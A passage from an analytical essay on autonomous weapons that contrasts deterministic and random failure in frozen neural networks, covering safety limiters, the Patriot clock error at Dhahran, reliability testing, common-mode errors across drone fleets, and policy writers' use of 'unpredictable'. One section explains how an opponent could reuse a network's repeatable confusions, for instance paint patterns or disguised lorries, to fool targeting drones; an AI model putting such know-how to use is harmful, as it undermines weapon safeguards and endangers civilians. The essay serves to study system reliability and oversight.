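Saab has since flown agents of its own. It announced them on 3 November 2026, and Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) reports that they controlled a Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios after millions of simulated flight hours. Saab says it built safety and control into the development from the start, but the published accounts do not name any specific safeguards. The Bulgarian news site Таралеж, in *Изкуственият интелект поема контрола над изтребител в Швеция*, points out that the company has not published the number of flights or their exact dates and individual results. Nilsson told reporters that operational use could be a few months to several years away, depending on the Swedish armed forces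 and their procurement agency.

None of these accounts establishes whether the policy in the aircraft was deterministic. A deterministic policy is more likely, because test crews have good reason to want repeatable behaviour, but self-play rewards an agent for being hard to anticipate, and Helsing has not said how Centaur selects its actions. The weights of Saab's own agents may not have been frozen. Dagens PS's *Saab*, drawing on the company's statement, reports that the agents must be able to learn and adapt, which may describe their training or their behaviour in service.

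### What a limiter can promise

Engineers can surround a network with conventional software that overrides it. The simplest form clips a command. If the aircraft must never bank more than 60° to either side, the software passes on

min(60, max(−60, a))

in place of the network's command a. A command of 75° becomes 60°, one of 20° passes through unchanged, and the guarantee holds whatever the network computes, so nobody has to analyse the network to prove it.

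The guarantee limits the range of outcomes but does little to help predict which one will occur. Suppose the network can command any bank angle from −90 to 90 degrees, in whole degrees. An observer who considers all 181 possibilities equally likely has log₂ 181 ≈ 7.5 bits of uncertainty. The limiter rules out every dangerously steep bank, but it leaves 121 possibilities, so the same observer still has 6.9 bits of uncertainty.

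A more elaborate limiter takes over only when the situation becomes dangerous. The drone could carry a conventional program that applies u = 1.5x whenever the offset exceeds 1.2 m. After the gust to 1.6 m, this program commands a correction of 2.4, and the next offset is 3.2 − 2.4 = 0.8 m. The drone is safe if its control surfaces can deliver that correction. If they can manage only 1.5, no software can recover a drone that is more than 1.5 m off track. The engineer then has to set the program's limit far enough below 1.5 m that no likely gust will carry the drone past that point.

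Such a limiter also introduces a new dividing line at 1.2 m. Just below it, the network's correction of 1.5 takes the drone to 0.9 m, and just above it, the program's correction of 1.8 takes the drone to 0.6 m. Two drones that start a ten-millionth of a metre apart on either side of the line can therefore be 30 cm apart one step later. The gap then halves at every step, so it is harmless here. A network trained without the limiter may perform worse, because the override can leave the aircraft in positions that the network's own commands would never have produced.

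The X-62A has carried limiters of this general type. A second programme in April 2026, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules that stop an agent from breaking operational limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). Such rules suit quantities that an aircraft measures directly, such as height, speed and position. For a weapon, they could confine any attack to a set area and time period. They can't check whether an object in that area is a tank, so they leave that identification to the network. The test aircraft also carry a pilot who can overrule both the network and the limiter. A loitering munition has nobody aboard, so if the enemy jams its radio link, only the automatic limits can restrain the network.

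## Testing and fleet risk when failures repeat exactly

Automatic limits can keep a munition inside a set area, but anyone who sends it there still needs to know how often its network will mistake a bus for a tank. Engineers have estimated failure rates for decades, and they treat broken parts differently from design errors.

### Parts that break and designs that are wrong

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, sorts every failure into two classes. A random hardware failure happens at a random time because a part has degraded, as when a solder joint cracks after years of vibration. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, explains that "random" here means "your kit breaks". A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures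 or something similar will eliminate it.

Any failure other than a random hardware failure is systematic, including errors in software and safety requirements. The one-unit network reports every 12 m bus as a tank, so this error is systematic. A technician can fix a cracked joint by replacing it, but a replacement drone of the same model will still report the bus as a tank.

Engineers can forecast random failures more easily than systematic ones. If a type of chip fails on average once in a million hours, a fleet of 1,000 drones that fly 1,000 hours each should lose about one chip, although nobody knows which. The notes Ladkin quotes from the standard give no such figure for systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. The bus error, for example, is certain whenever a bus appears, so its frequency depends on the traffic.

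### A clock error at Dhahran

Systematic failures occurred in weapons long before neural networks were used in them. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A nearby Patriot air-defence battery had failed to track the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

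When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer calculated a window in the sky where the missile should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. The calculation used the time since someone had switched the system on. The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the computer then had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the result fell short by a tiny amount for every tick. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3,600,000 times and the error was 0.3433 seconds:

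0.3433 / 3,600,000 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds per tick.

A Scud travels so fast that this mattered. GAO calculated how far the window moved:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target lay outside the window. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

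The failure was not random. The same battery could have tracked the same Scud in its first hour of running, because the elapsed time was part of the computer's internal state. The designers had expected a Patriot to defend against aircraft and to stay in one place for only a few hours, so they had not prepared it for 100 hours of running, much as the one-unit network had not been prepared for the bus.

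On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50 per cent, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so one multiplication gives the limit of 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate it because they assumed that nobody else ran a Patriot for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

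Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates may be right if the software then took two days to reach Dhahran.

### A fault with no line of code

GAO's investigators could look at the machine instructions that caused the tracking error, and they checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations. A network's error can't be traced to a specific place in this way. The developers of the one-unit network can change its constants, but the output of a single unit can only rise with length, fall with length or stay level. Any constants that stop it reporting the 12 m bus while it still reports the 7 m tank will also make it report the 4 m car. The developers need to add a second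 unit and then find new constants for the whole network.

When an image network with 138 million weights fails to recognise a bus, the usual remedy is to add pictures of buses to the training data and retrain it. Retraining changes many weights at once, so it can also change the network's output for pictures unrelated to buses. The retrained network might recognise the bus but miss a tank that the earlier version detected.

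Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair to conventional software may also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the software. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without failure. But a programmer who corrects a time conversion can search the code for everything that uses it. Nobody can list everything that retraining a network affects, so it is much harder to justify testing only the part that changed.

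### How a fixed answer gets an error rate

A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same picture, so that answer is either always right or always wrong. What does it mean, then, to say that such a network is wrong "5 per cent of the time"?

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, answered this question for software in general. Each input leads to a correct or an incorrect output, but the surroundings supply the inputs in an unpredictable sequence, and so the errors also come at unpredictable times. In symbols,

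error rate = Σ P(x) e(x),

where P(x) is the chance that input x turns up, e(x) is 1 if the program gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and the sum runs over all inputs. For a deterministic program, all the chance is in P(x).

Suppose 2 per cent of the vehicles on a country road are 12 m buses and the rest are 4 m cars and 7 m tanks. The one-unit network has an error rate of 2 per cent there. Outside a bus station, where 40 per cent of the vehicles are buses, its error rate is 40 per cent with the same constants. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. A supplier's error rate is therefore incomplete without a description of the scenes it applies to.

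To get a rate over time, Butler and Finelli assume that each input has the same chance p of causing an error. If a program handles K inputs an hour, then

P(at least one error in t hours) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

A controller that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 36,000 inputs an hour. At an error rate of one per million inputs, it has a 3.5 per cent chance of making at least one error in an hour.

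The formula assumes that inputs are drawn independently, which is a poor fit for camera frames. If a drone circles a bus for a minute and gets every frame wrong at ten frames a second, it makes 600 errors in one encounter and then perhaps none for a week. Counting encounters instead of frames gives a figure closer to what a commander wants to know.

### Can a design fault have a probability?

Engineers have argued for decades about whether such figures are meaningful for software. Butler and Finelli of NASA objected mainly on practical grounds. They considered a typical requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which implies about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years.

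Littlewood and Strigini insisted that software needs a number if the rest of the system has one, but they were hardly more optimistic about getting it from tests. Consider an observer who starts out with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failure. On their analysis, that observer should believe that

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 9 per cent chance of running for another 10,000. To expect a billion hours without failure, an observer would have to watch the system run that long without failing, or have other very strong reasons to expect it.

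Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject failure probabilities for software altogether. They note that IEC 61508 accepts statistical testing of software, while DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, does not use failure-rate predictions, and they side with DO-178C. In one of their examples, a program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. In another, a program that cannot handle 29 February could have run without a fault for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016, then failed on 29 February 2020.

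In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reply to this school of thought that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. An engineer who can't tell whether a program contains a leap-year fault has epistemic uncertainty, and probability is the natural way to express how strong it is. They said they would give this kind of uncertainty more emphasis if they were rewriting their 1993 paper.

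The counter and the leap day seem to show that a test can leave out the conditions that matter, but they don't show that no error rate exists. The leap day is the more relevant example for weapons that use image classifiers. If a classifier keeps no memory between pictures, the network can't contain a counter that runs out, although the software around it can, as in the Patriot. But the classifier is fully exposed to changes in its surroundings, and it reacts to many more of them than a calendar program does.

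The amount of testing required is also less of an obstacle here than it was for Butler and Finelli, who were concerned with failures too rare to wait for. Image networks make errors far more often. One road-sign network misread 3.55 per cent of ordinary German signs, and a few hundred scenes are enough to measure a rate of that size if they are well chosen, which is the hard part.

### Three hundred flawless trials

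Suppose a team shows a frozen network 300 scenes, drawn independently from those it will meet in service, and the network gets every one right. Its error rate p may still be above zero. The chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^300, and the largest p that leaves this chance at 5 per cent or more satisfies

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a system completes 300 trials without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of 300 flawless trials would be less than 5 per cent. One error in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. For n flawless trials the bound is approximately 3/n, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. A table from IEC 61508 that Daniels and Tudor reproduce also gives 300 failure-free uses for a rate of 1 in 100 at 95 per cent confidence, and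 460 at 99 per cent.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent, and it is easy to lose that independence by accident when testing a deterministic system. Running a frozen network 300 times on one stored picture gives the same result every time, so it counts as a single trial, unlike 300 throws of a die. Three hundred frames of one parked tank provide little more evidence than that, so a tester who wants more has to find more scenes.

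The scenes also have to resemble those in service. If the one-unit network's testers draw 300 vehicles from a road with only 4 m cars and 7 m tanks, it will pass, and the 1 per cent bound will be correct for that road. Now suppose that 10 per cent of the vehicles in the area of operations are of kinds absent from the test. The test has no bearing on them, so the network may get all of them wrong, and the bound becomes

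0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%.

Running 3,000 trials on the original road instead of 300 would lower the test bound to 0.1 per cent, but the overall bound would still be about 10.1 per cent. This is a practical case of Young's hidden-bit example, because more data from the same place barely reduces the main uncertainty. A proof covering a whole range of inputs would avoid sampling, but nobody can specify the full range of pictures that show a tank.

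Daniels and Tudor say that a reliability claim covers only the version tested, on the same hardware, and that after any change testing must start again unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results.

### Ten drones and one network

A buyer may hope that numbers make up for the errors of a single drone. Take ten drones, each of which misidentifies the object in 5 per cent of scenes. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong about the same scene is

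0.05^10 ≈ 0.0000000000001,

or about one in ten trillion. If all ten carry the same frozen network and receive the same picture, they compute the same answer, and the chance is 5 per cent.

The average gives no hint of this difference. The expected number of errors per scene is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 in both fleets, but the errors are distributed very differently:

| Drones in error | Independent errors | Same network, same picture |
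|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 95% |
| Exactly one | 31.5% | 0 |
| Two or more | 8.6% | 5% |
| Six or more | about 1 in 360,000 | 5% |
| All ten | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

When several units fail together because they share a fault, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Whether this is worse than independent failure depends on how many drones must agree before the fleet attacks. If one drone's mistaken report is enough, the independent fleet will attack wrongly in 40 per cent of scenes and the identical fleet in only 5 per cent. If a majority must agree, independent errors almost never cause a wrong attack, but the identical fleet still attacks wrongly in 5 per cent of scenes.

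For drones running the same network to fail together, they also have to be looking at the same thing. Ten such drones flying over ten unrelated towns can make errors independently, because the scenes are independent. Their errors stop being independent when something changes in all ten towns at once, such as the first snow of the winter.

Six Patriot batteries defended Dhahran's airfields and seaports. Any that had been running the old software for more than about 20 hours would have had the same blind spot, however well its crew maintained it. Components that designers assume are independent can also fail together because of how they are wired. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) calculates a drone's reliability by treating its safety monitor and mission computer as independent, but acknowledges that a shared power supply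 or clock line could bring both down.

*Computing on the Fly* (2026), a workshop report on drone computing, attributes much of the difficulty of verifying fleets to "non-deterministic" AI, whose models "may produce different outputs for identical inputs". Timing effects or sampling can cause this, but engineers can mostly prevent it. Determinism alone does not make a fleet safe, because drones running the same deterministic network will all make the same mistake when given the same input.

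### What a different angle changes

In practice no two drones receive the same picture. One drone may see the front of a vehicle while another sees its side, and the same fixed network may misidentify the vehicle from the front but not from the side. But the network will probably misidentify some vehicles from every direction, for instance because they have an unfamiliar shape or a net over them.

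A simple model shows how much these scenes matter. Let a share q of scenes mislead every drone, and in the remaining scenes let each drone err independently with probability e. To keep each drone's error rate at 5 per cent,

q + (1 − q) e = 0.05.

If q is 4 per cent, e is about 1 per cent, and all ten drones err together in 4 per cent of scenes. If q is 0.1 per cent, e is 4.9 per cent and the drones' errors look almost independent. All ten still err together in one scene in 1,000, about ten billion times as often as they would if their errors were fully independent. A test of 300 scenes would probably include no such case.

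Some evidence suggests that errors shared by many networks are the most likely to persist when the picture changes. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) altered pictures that a model had misidentified and recorded how often the same wrong answer came back. In one set of images, it came back in 61 per cent of cases when at least three quarters of the models from other families had made the same mistake, and in 27 per cent when at most a quarter had. In a more diverse set, the figures were 19 and 6 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide to how often flying round a vehicle would change a wrong answer, because the study altered existing pictures rather than moving the camera, and the comparison did not allow for how confident each model was.

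A different kind of sensor changes the input more than a different angle does. Low sun can blind a camera and leave a radar's range measurements intact. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software that combines camera, laser and radar data often treats the sensors' faults as independent. A frozen frame or a delay corrupts the data before the software combines it, so the extra sensors may not help.

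### What different networks change

The buyer could order ten networks from ten suppliers instead of giving every drone the same one. Knight and Leveson tried the equivalent with conventional software in a 1980s experiment. According to Butler and Finelli, the experiment produced 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of the inputs, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

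Littlewood and Strigini give a reason that applies even if the teams never exchange a word. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, and another version is then more likely to fail too. Suppose 10 per cent of scenes are hard, with every network wrong about each of them 41 per cent of the time, and the other 90 per cent are easy, with an error rate of 1 per cent. The average is still

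0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05.

Even if the ten networks err independently on each individual scene, the chance that all ten are wrong is now

0.1 × 0.41^10 + 0.9 × 0.01^10 ≈ 0.000013,

or about one in 75,000 instead of one in ten trillion. Nobody has copied anybody's mistakes. The hard scenes are simply hard for everyone.

Real models do worse than this, because they often share training data as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different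 companies. A buyer who picks the best network from each supplier may therefore get less variety than expected.

Voting among such models can reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

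These figures come from language models answering questions and are not error rates for targeting networks. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, study a closer case, in which several object detectors or several cameras serve one vehicle in a driving simulator. They set an upper and a lower limit on what any voting rule can achieve. For example, given a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog, two detectors might both find the person, while only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. A perfect rule would get two of the three objects right, and the worst would get one. No rule can recover the dog, because neither detector reported it.

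Mixing networks still has some value. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the Knight and Leveson data, in which a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times as reliable as a single version. The gain would have been much larger if the versions had failed independently. The gain from using ten suppliers would depend on whether they collected their own pictures or adapted the same public model. A buyer can find out by running all ten networks on the same difficult scenes and counting the errors they have in common.

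### When a second look adds nothing

An operator who doubts a report may ask the drone to look again. Suppose that half the objects in an area are tanks, and that the network reports a tank for 95 per cent of the tanks and 5 per cent of everything else. After one report, the chance that the object is a tank is 95 per cent. A second report whose errors were independent of those in the first would raise it to

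0.95² / (0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 99.7%.

If a frozen network's report has a 95 per cent chance of being right, running the network again on the same picture will give the same report and leave that chance unchanged. An operator who treats the two reports as independent evidence will put the risk of error at 0.3 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Sensor noise makes a second picture of an unchanged scene slightly different, but that helps only with objects near the boundary between the network's categories. The operator needs a different angle, a different sensor or another person to learn more about the object.

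Models that sample their answers also tend to repeat their mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models that take both pictures and text, running each one three times on the same images. The models had to follow a path in each image and list its eight colours in order. When two runs of one model both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Chance could not produce this much agreement, because so many wrong sequences are possible.

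### Replaying a failure

Exact repetition helps investigators. A note to IEC 61508 says that simulating the cause of a systematic failure can bring the failure about. With a frozen network, investigators can reproduce an error on a bench if they have the picture, the internal state and the exact software, and if the bench computer does the arithmetic as the weapon did. They can then vary the picture, for example by removing snow from it, to find out what the error depends on. If rerunning the original picture gives a different answer, they know to look for a cause elsewhere, such as a timing fault.

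Reproducing a failure requires a recording of the input. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared these might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and the data they passed on revealed the shift in the window. Recording the input to an image network takes modest storage. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 150 kilobytes, so ten a second come to 5.4 gigabytes an hour. However, a loitering munition's memory is destroyed when it hits its target, so it would have to transmit the last pictures before impact, over a radio link that the enemy may be jamming.

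Exact repetition also makes a repair easy to check, but only for the recorded case. One run on the stored picture shows whether the retrained network now identifies the bus correctly, whereas a stochastic system would need many runs. That run does not show whether the network will identify other buses, or whether it still recognises the tanks that the old network recognised. A careful developer will keep every recorded failure, test each new version on all of them, and add test scenes that were not used in training.

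### Using a failure again

An opponent benefits from repetition in the same way. If a pattern of paint once makes a drone overlook a lorry, it will do so again whenever that drone, or any other with the same weights, receives a sufficiently similar picture. How similar it must be depends on the error. An error far from the dividing line, like the one about the bus, persists through large changes in light and distance, while an error that depends on a single pixel may disappear as soon as the camera moves.

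A network also repeats its errors on pictures that are similar but not identical. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) recorded which classes a model confused, such as a song sparrow with a fox sparrow, and then tested it on new pictures. On the new pictures, 94.2 per cent of its errors repeated a recorded confusion, and the 100 most common confusions accounted for 45.5 per cent of all the errors. An opponent who learns that a network mistakes one kind of lorry for an ambulance may therefore have found a way to disguise many lorries. The developer can list these confusions before the weapon enters service, and has the advantage of owning the network.

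The opponent first has to discover the failure, by capturing a drone or by watching what the drones do and don't attack. After that, the outcome depends partly on speed, because one software update can correct every drone in the fleet, but they all keep the fault until it arrives. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran ten days after its release.

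## Why weapons-policy writing treats the two as one

An error that repeats exactly needs different tests and repairs from one that occurs by chance. But writers on weapons policy tend to call both "unpredictable", and some call a system "stochastic" for reasons unrelated to chance. This habit has several possible explanations, and the texts support some much better than others.

An author's reasons are usually more informative than the adjective. To sort them, it helps to ask whether the author would still worry if a weapon in the same internal state were guaranteed to respond in the same way to the same scene. That guarantee would remove a worry that the software picks its answers at random, but a worry that nobody ever tested the weapon on buses would remain, because the weapon could consistently respond wrongly to every bus.

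### Surprise described as chance

The mismatch between the word "stochastic" and the reasons given for it is clearest in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Its list of safety problems includes the statement "Machine learning systems are stochastic, and so predictability is a challenge." The paper explains in the next sentence that human experience and expectations do not constrain the machine. But they would not constrain a program that made the same strange choice every time, either. For support, UNIDIR cites a news article about Google from March 2016, the month in which the company's program AlphaGo beat a top player at the board game Go.

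The list also includes the claims that operators do not fully understand what a trained network has learned, that techniques for finding out are crude, and that nobody can formally prove how such a system will behave. (The last claim became too sweeping within a year, when Katz and colleagues published proofs about collision-avoidance networks.) All of these problems could affect a network that never varied.

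UNIDIR's examples also concern novel inputs rather than chance. In one, a weapon has permission to attack any unidentified moving vehicle and may not recognise that the situation has changed when an ambulance or a bus full of civilians appears. In another, developers train a network to recognise tanks, but it learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. UNIDIR says this story may be apocryphal. If it happened, the network followed a consistent rule, and anyone who knew that rule could have predicted its answers from the weather. A diagram in the paper lists about 20 possible causes of failure, from coding errors and jamming to civilians used as shields, and none of them is a random draw.

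Ilachinski (2017) uses even stronger language in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a report for CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military. He writes that AI, "at its core, is fundamentally unpredictable", after listing ten achievements from 2016 that he takes as evidence that AI can surprise even its developers. His example is again AlphaGo, which in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol made a move so unexpected that Lee left the room for 15 minutes.

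Surprise depends on what the observer expected. To find out whether the move was also random, someone would have to restore the program to the same state, set up the same position and see whether it played a different move. Neither Ilachinski nor UNIDIR mentions such a test.

People can also be surprised by a move and still be confident about the result. Most amateurs cannot foresee a champion's moves, but they would bet on the champion. This may reassure the makers of an air-combat agent, since an odd manoeuvre does no harm if the aircraft stays safe and wins. The same reasoning does not apply to a targeting network, because its output for the next vehicle is the result that matters.

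"Fundamentally" suggests a doubt that no amount of work could reduce, but more testing and analysis would reduce the doubt caused by most of the difficulties Ilachinski goes on to list, though never to zero. A weapon has too many possible states for testers to search them all. Its surroundings change, and existing trials follow a script. Complex systems may also show "emergent" behaviour, which nobody designed into any single part.

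The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, required testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and required weapons to "function as anticipated" against enemies who adapt. Ilachinski argued that existing tests made no provision for either. The directive's wording concerns foresight, since a weapon with no randomness could still fail to function as anticipated. The Pentagon replaced this version in 2023.

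The 2026 workshop report on drone computing applied the word "non-deterministic" to AI. None of the requirements Ilachinski quotes contains that word, so they cannot show what a US tester means by it today. The tester could mean that repeat runs give different outputs, or only that no engineer specified the outputs in advance. A test plan would have to specify which meaning applies, because repeat runs can detect only the first.

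### Weapons that go on learning

Several authors' typical example of an unpredictable weapon is one that keeps learning after its release. The ethicist Wendell Wallach (2016) warned in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the Geneva talks, that learning can change the algorithm that processes information as well as the information itself. He considered it impossible to retest a system that is constantly learning, and called it "foolhardy" to deploy systems that can alter their own programming.

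Ilachinski likewise assumes that a weapon must be able to learn without supervision to adapt to changing conditions. Testers would then have to recertify it periodically, at intervals that depend on its experience. Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* says that a soldier trained on one M777 howitzer can operate any other, but that machine learning will make autonomous weapons less interchangeable.

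In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, Emily Defina, a legal adviser with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that people have also called weapons with machine learning "unpredictable by design", but she doesn't name anyone who did. The two reasons she gives are that such weapons "essentially write their own rules and code" and that they can even continue to learn and change over time. The first reason describes training, which ends before a frozen network is released, and the second does not apply to frozen networks.

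When the weights are frozen, the howitzer comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Two drones that carry the same weights file compute the same function, whereas two howitzers differ at least slightly in barrel wear. What a crew learns about one drone's network therefore also applies to the other's.

Even a weapon that keeps learning need not be random. Suppose the one-unit network lowered its dividing line by 0.1 m each time an operator confirmed a tank. The line starts at 5.0 m, so the network does not report a 4.8 m van as a tank. After three confirmed tanks the line is at 4.7 m, and the network reports the same van as a tank. Soldiers unaware of the adjustments would see two different reports on the same van and might well call the weapon random. Someone with a record of the confirmations could calculate the line's position, which is part of the weapon's internal state, and so predict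 both reports exactly.

This example could easily lead people to confuse the terms. A reader who has it in mind will expect a neural network to give different answers to the same picture at different times, and may expect the same of a frozen one. Wallach, Ilachinski, Defina and the Future of Life Institute all rely on field learning, which is good evidence that it was a standard example. It is plausible that the example led people to treat frozen networks as random, but this is an inference.

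### A probability of what?

Wallach also defined a predictable weapon for the Geneva delegates as one that, within the limits of the task it was designed for, behaves as anticipated and brings about the intended result. He added that nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and that there are "only degrees of predictability, which in theory can be represented as a probability".

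The remark about physics overstates how predictable physical laws make a system, since a system can follow an exact law and still be chaotic. The remark about probability is sound but doesn't specify what the probability represents. It could describe a weapon that errs at random in one look out of twenty, or a person's uncertainty about how a weapon whose behaviour is fixed will respond.

Wallach's view of testing suggests that he mostly had the second in mind. He said that only exhaustive testing could establish whether a complex system would behave in an uncertain manner, and that such testing was very costly if not impossible. Running every input once in every internal state would establish this for a deterministic weapon, but not for one that chooses its outputs at random, because its next run could always differ. His list of reasons for failure also doesn't include random choice by the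 system. It covers human error, design flaws, accidents where nobody is at fault, misjudged probabilities, and rare events that nobody recognised as possible.

Reporting test results as rates makes the two kinds of doubt look alike. *Predictable AI*, a paper on how far people can anticipate AI systems, illustrates the problem with six driving systems that all have the same expected rate of valid outcomes, 62.5 per cent (*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023)). Two invented systems show how much such a figure can hide. The first always succeeds in five of eight equally common road conditions and always fails in the other three. The second has a 62.5 per cent chance of success in each condition. Anyone who has learned the first system's pattern can look out of the window and know what it will do. With the second, the uncertainty before every trip is

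− 0.625 log₂ 0.625 − 0.375 log₂ 0.375 ≈ 0.95 bits,

and looking at the weather does not reduce it.

The weapons texts give this explanation limited support. Wallach treats predictability as a matter of probability and defines risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. That product is the same whether the probability comes from chance or from ignorance. But neither UNIDIR nor Ilachinski bases the argument for unpredictability on error rates.

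A classifier's score could cause a similar misunderstanding. Someone who sees "tank, 0.93" may think the weapon has a 93 per cent chance of attacking. If the software attacks whenever the score is above 0.9, it will attack every time it computes a score of 0.93, and if the threshold is 0.95 it will never attack at that score.

There is hardly any evidence that policy writers have made this mistake. The title of "59 Percent Likely Hostile", an article in War on the Rocks' *AI and National Security* series, shows how such figures reach military readers, but the percentage describes the object, not the weapon's next action. None of the texts by Wallach, UNIDIR, Ilachinski or Defina discusses classifier scores, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

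### Random training and talkative machines

Training usually involves random draws, for example to set the initial weights. UNIDIR describes machine learning as the training of a "statistical model", and its paper may use "stochastic" because of how models are trained. The FAA's roadmap, which calls learned AI deterministic and then refers to "the stochastic nature of AI", may make the same mistake. But neither document gives training as the reason for the word, so this too is a guess.

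If this is correct, the mistake is like calling a pack of cards random after the dealer has shuffled it and put it on the table. The order is fixed by then, even if nobody knows it.

Experience with chatbots cannot explain how the vocabulary arose, because Wallach, UNIDIR and Ilachinski had all written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The machine that impressed authors in 2016 and 2017 was AlphaGo, which did so with a single move rather than by answering the same question differently. Chatbots seem a more obvious explanation today because many people have typed the same question twice and received different answers, and they may assume that an image classifier behaves likewise.

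Chatbots may have helped to keep the vocabulary in use since then. The workshop report's account of "non-deterministic" AI fits a language model that samples its output far better than it fits a frozen classifier, but the report does not show where the idea came from.

The most prominent recent text that readers could misapply in this way is *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), about Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that today's "frontier AI systems", the most capable general models, are not reliable enough for this. He added that such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that trained troops do, and that the guardrails they would need do not exist.

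Amodei mentions neither randomness nor novel inputs. His words could describe a model whose answers vary from run to run, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, or a model with both problems. He seems to think the problem can be reduced, since Anthropic offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability. This suggests he didn't mean pure chance, but he could still have meant sampling, which engineers can switch off.

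Amodei's claim is also limited to frontier models, which do not include a small frozen classifier in a drone. In the same paragraph he calls partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. Citing his statement as evidence that neural networks in weapons behave randomly adds a claim he did not make.

### An ordinary word

Ordinary English explains much of the confusion. People call anything they have trouble foreseeing "unpredictable", whatever the cause, so the word is used for both a roll of the dice and a toddler's behaviour.

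Some authors prefer to treat the two as one. In a podcast by Article 36, a disarmament group, Richard Moyes was reluctant to define predictability "in some sort of technical way" and focused instead on the people who use weapons and are responsible for using them appropriately. From their position, all the causes of doubt form a single problem. The presenter likewise asks whether weapons will do what we intend, which a weapon that behaves randomly and one that is consistently wrong can both fail to do.

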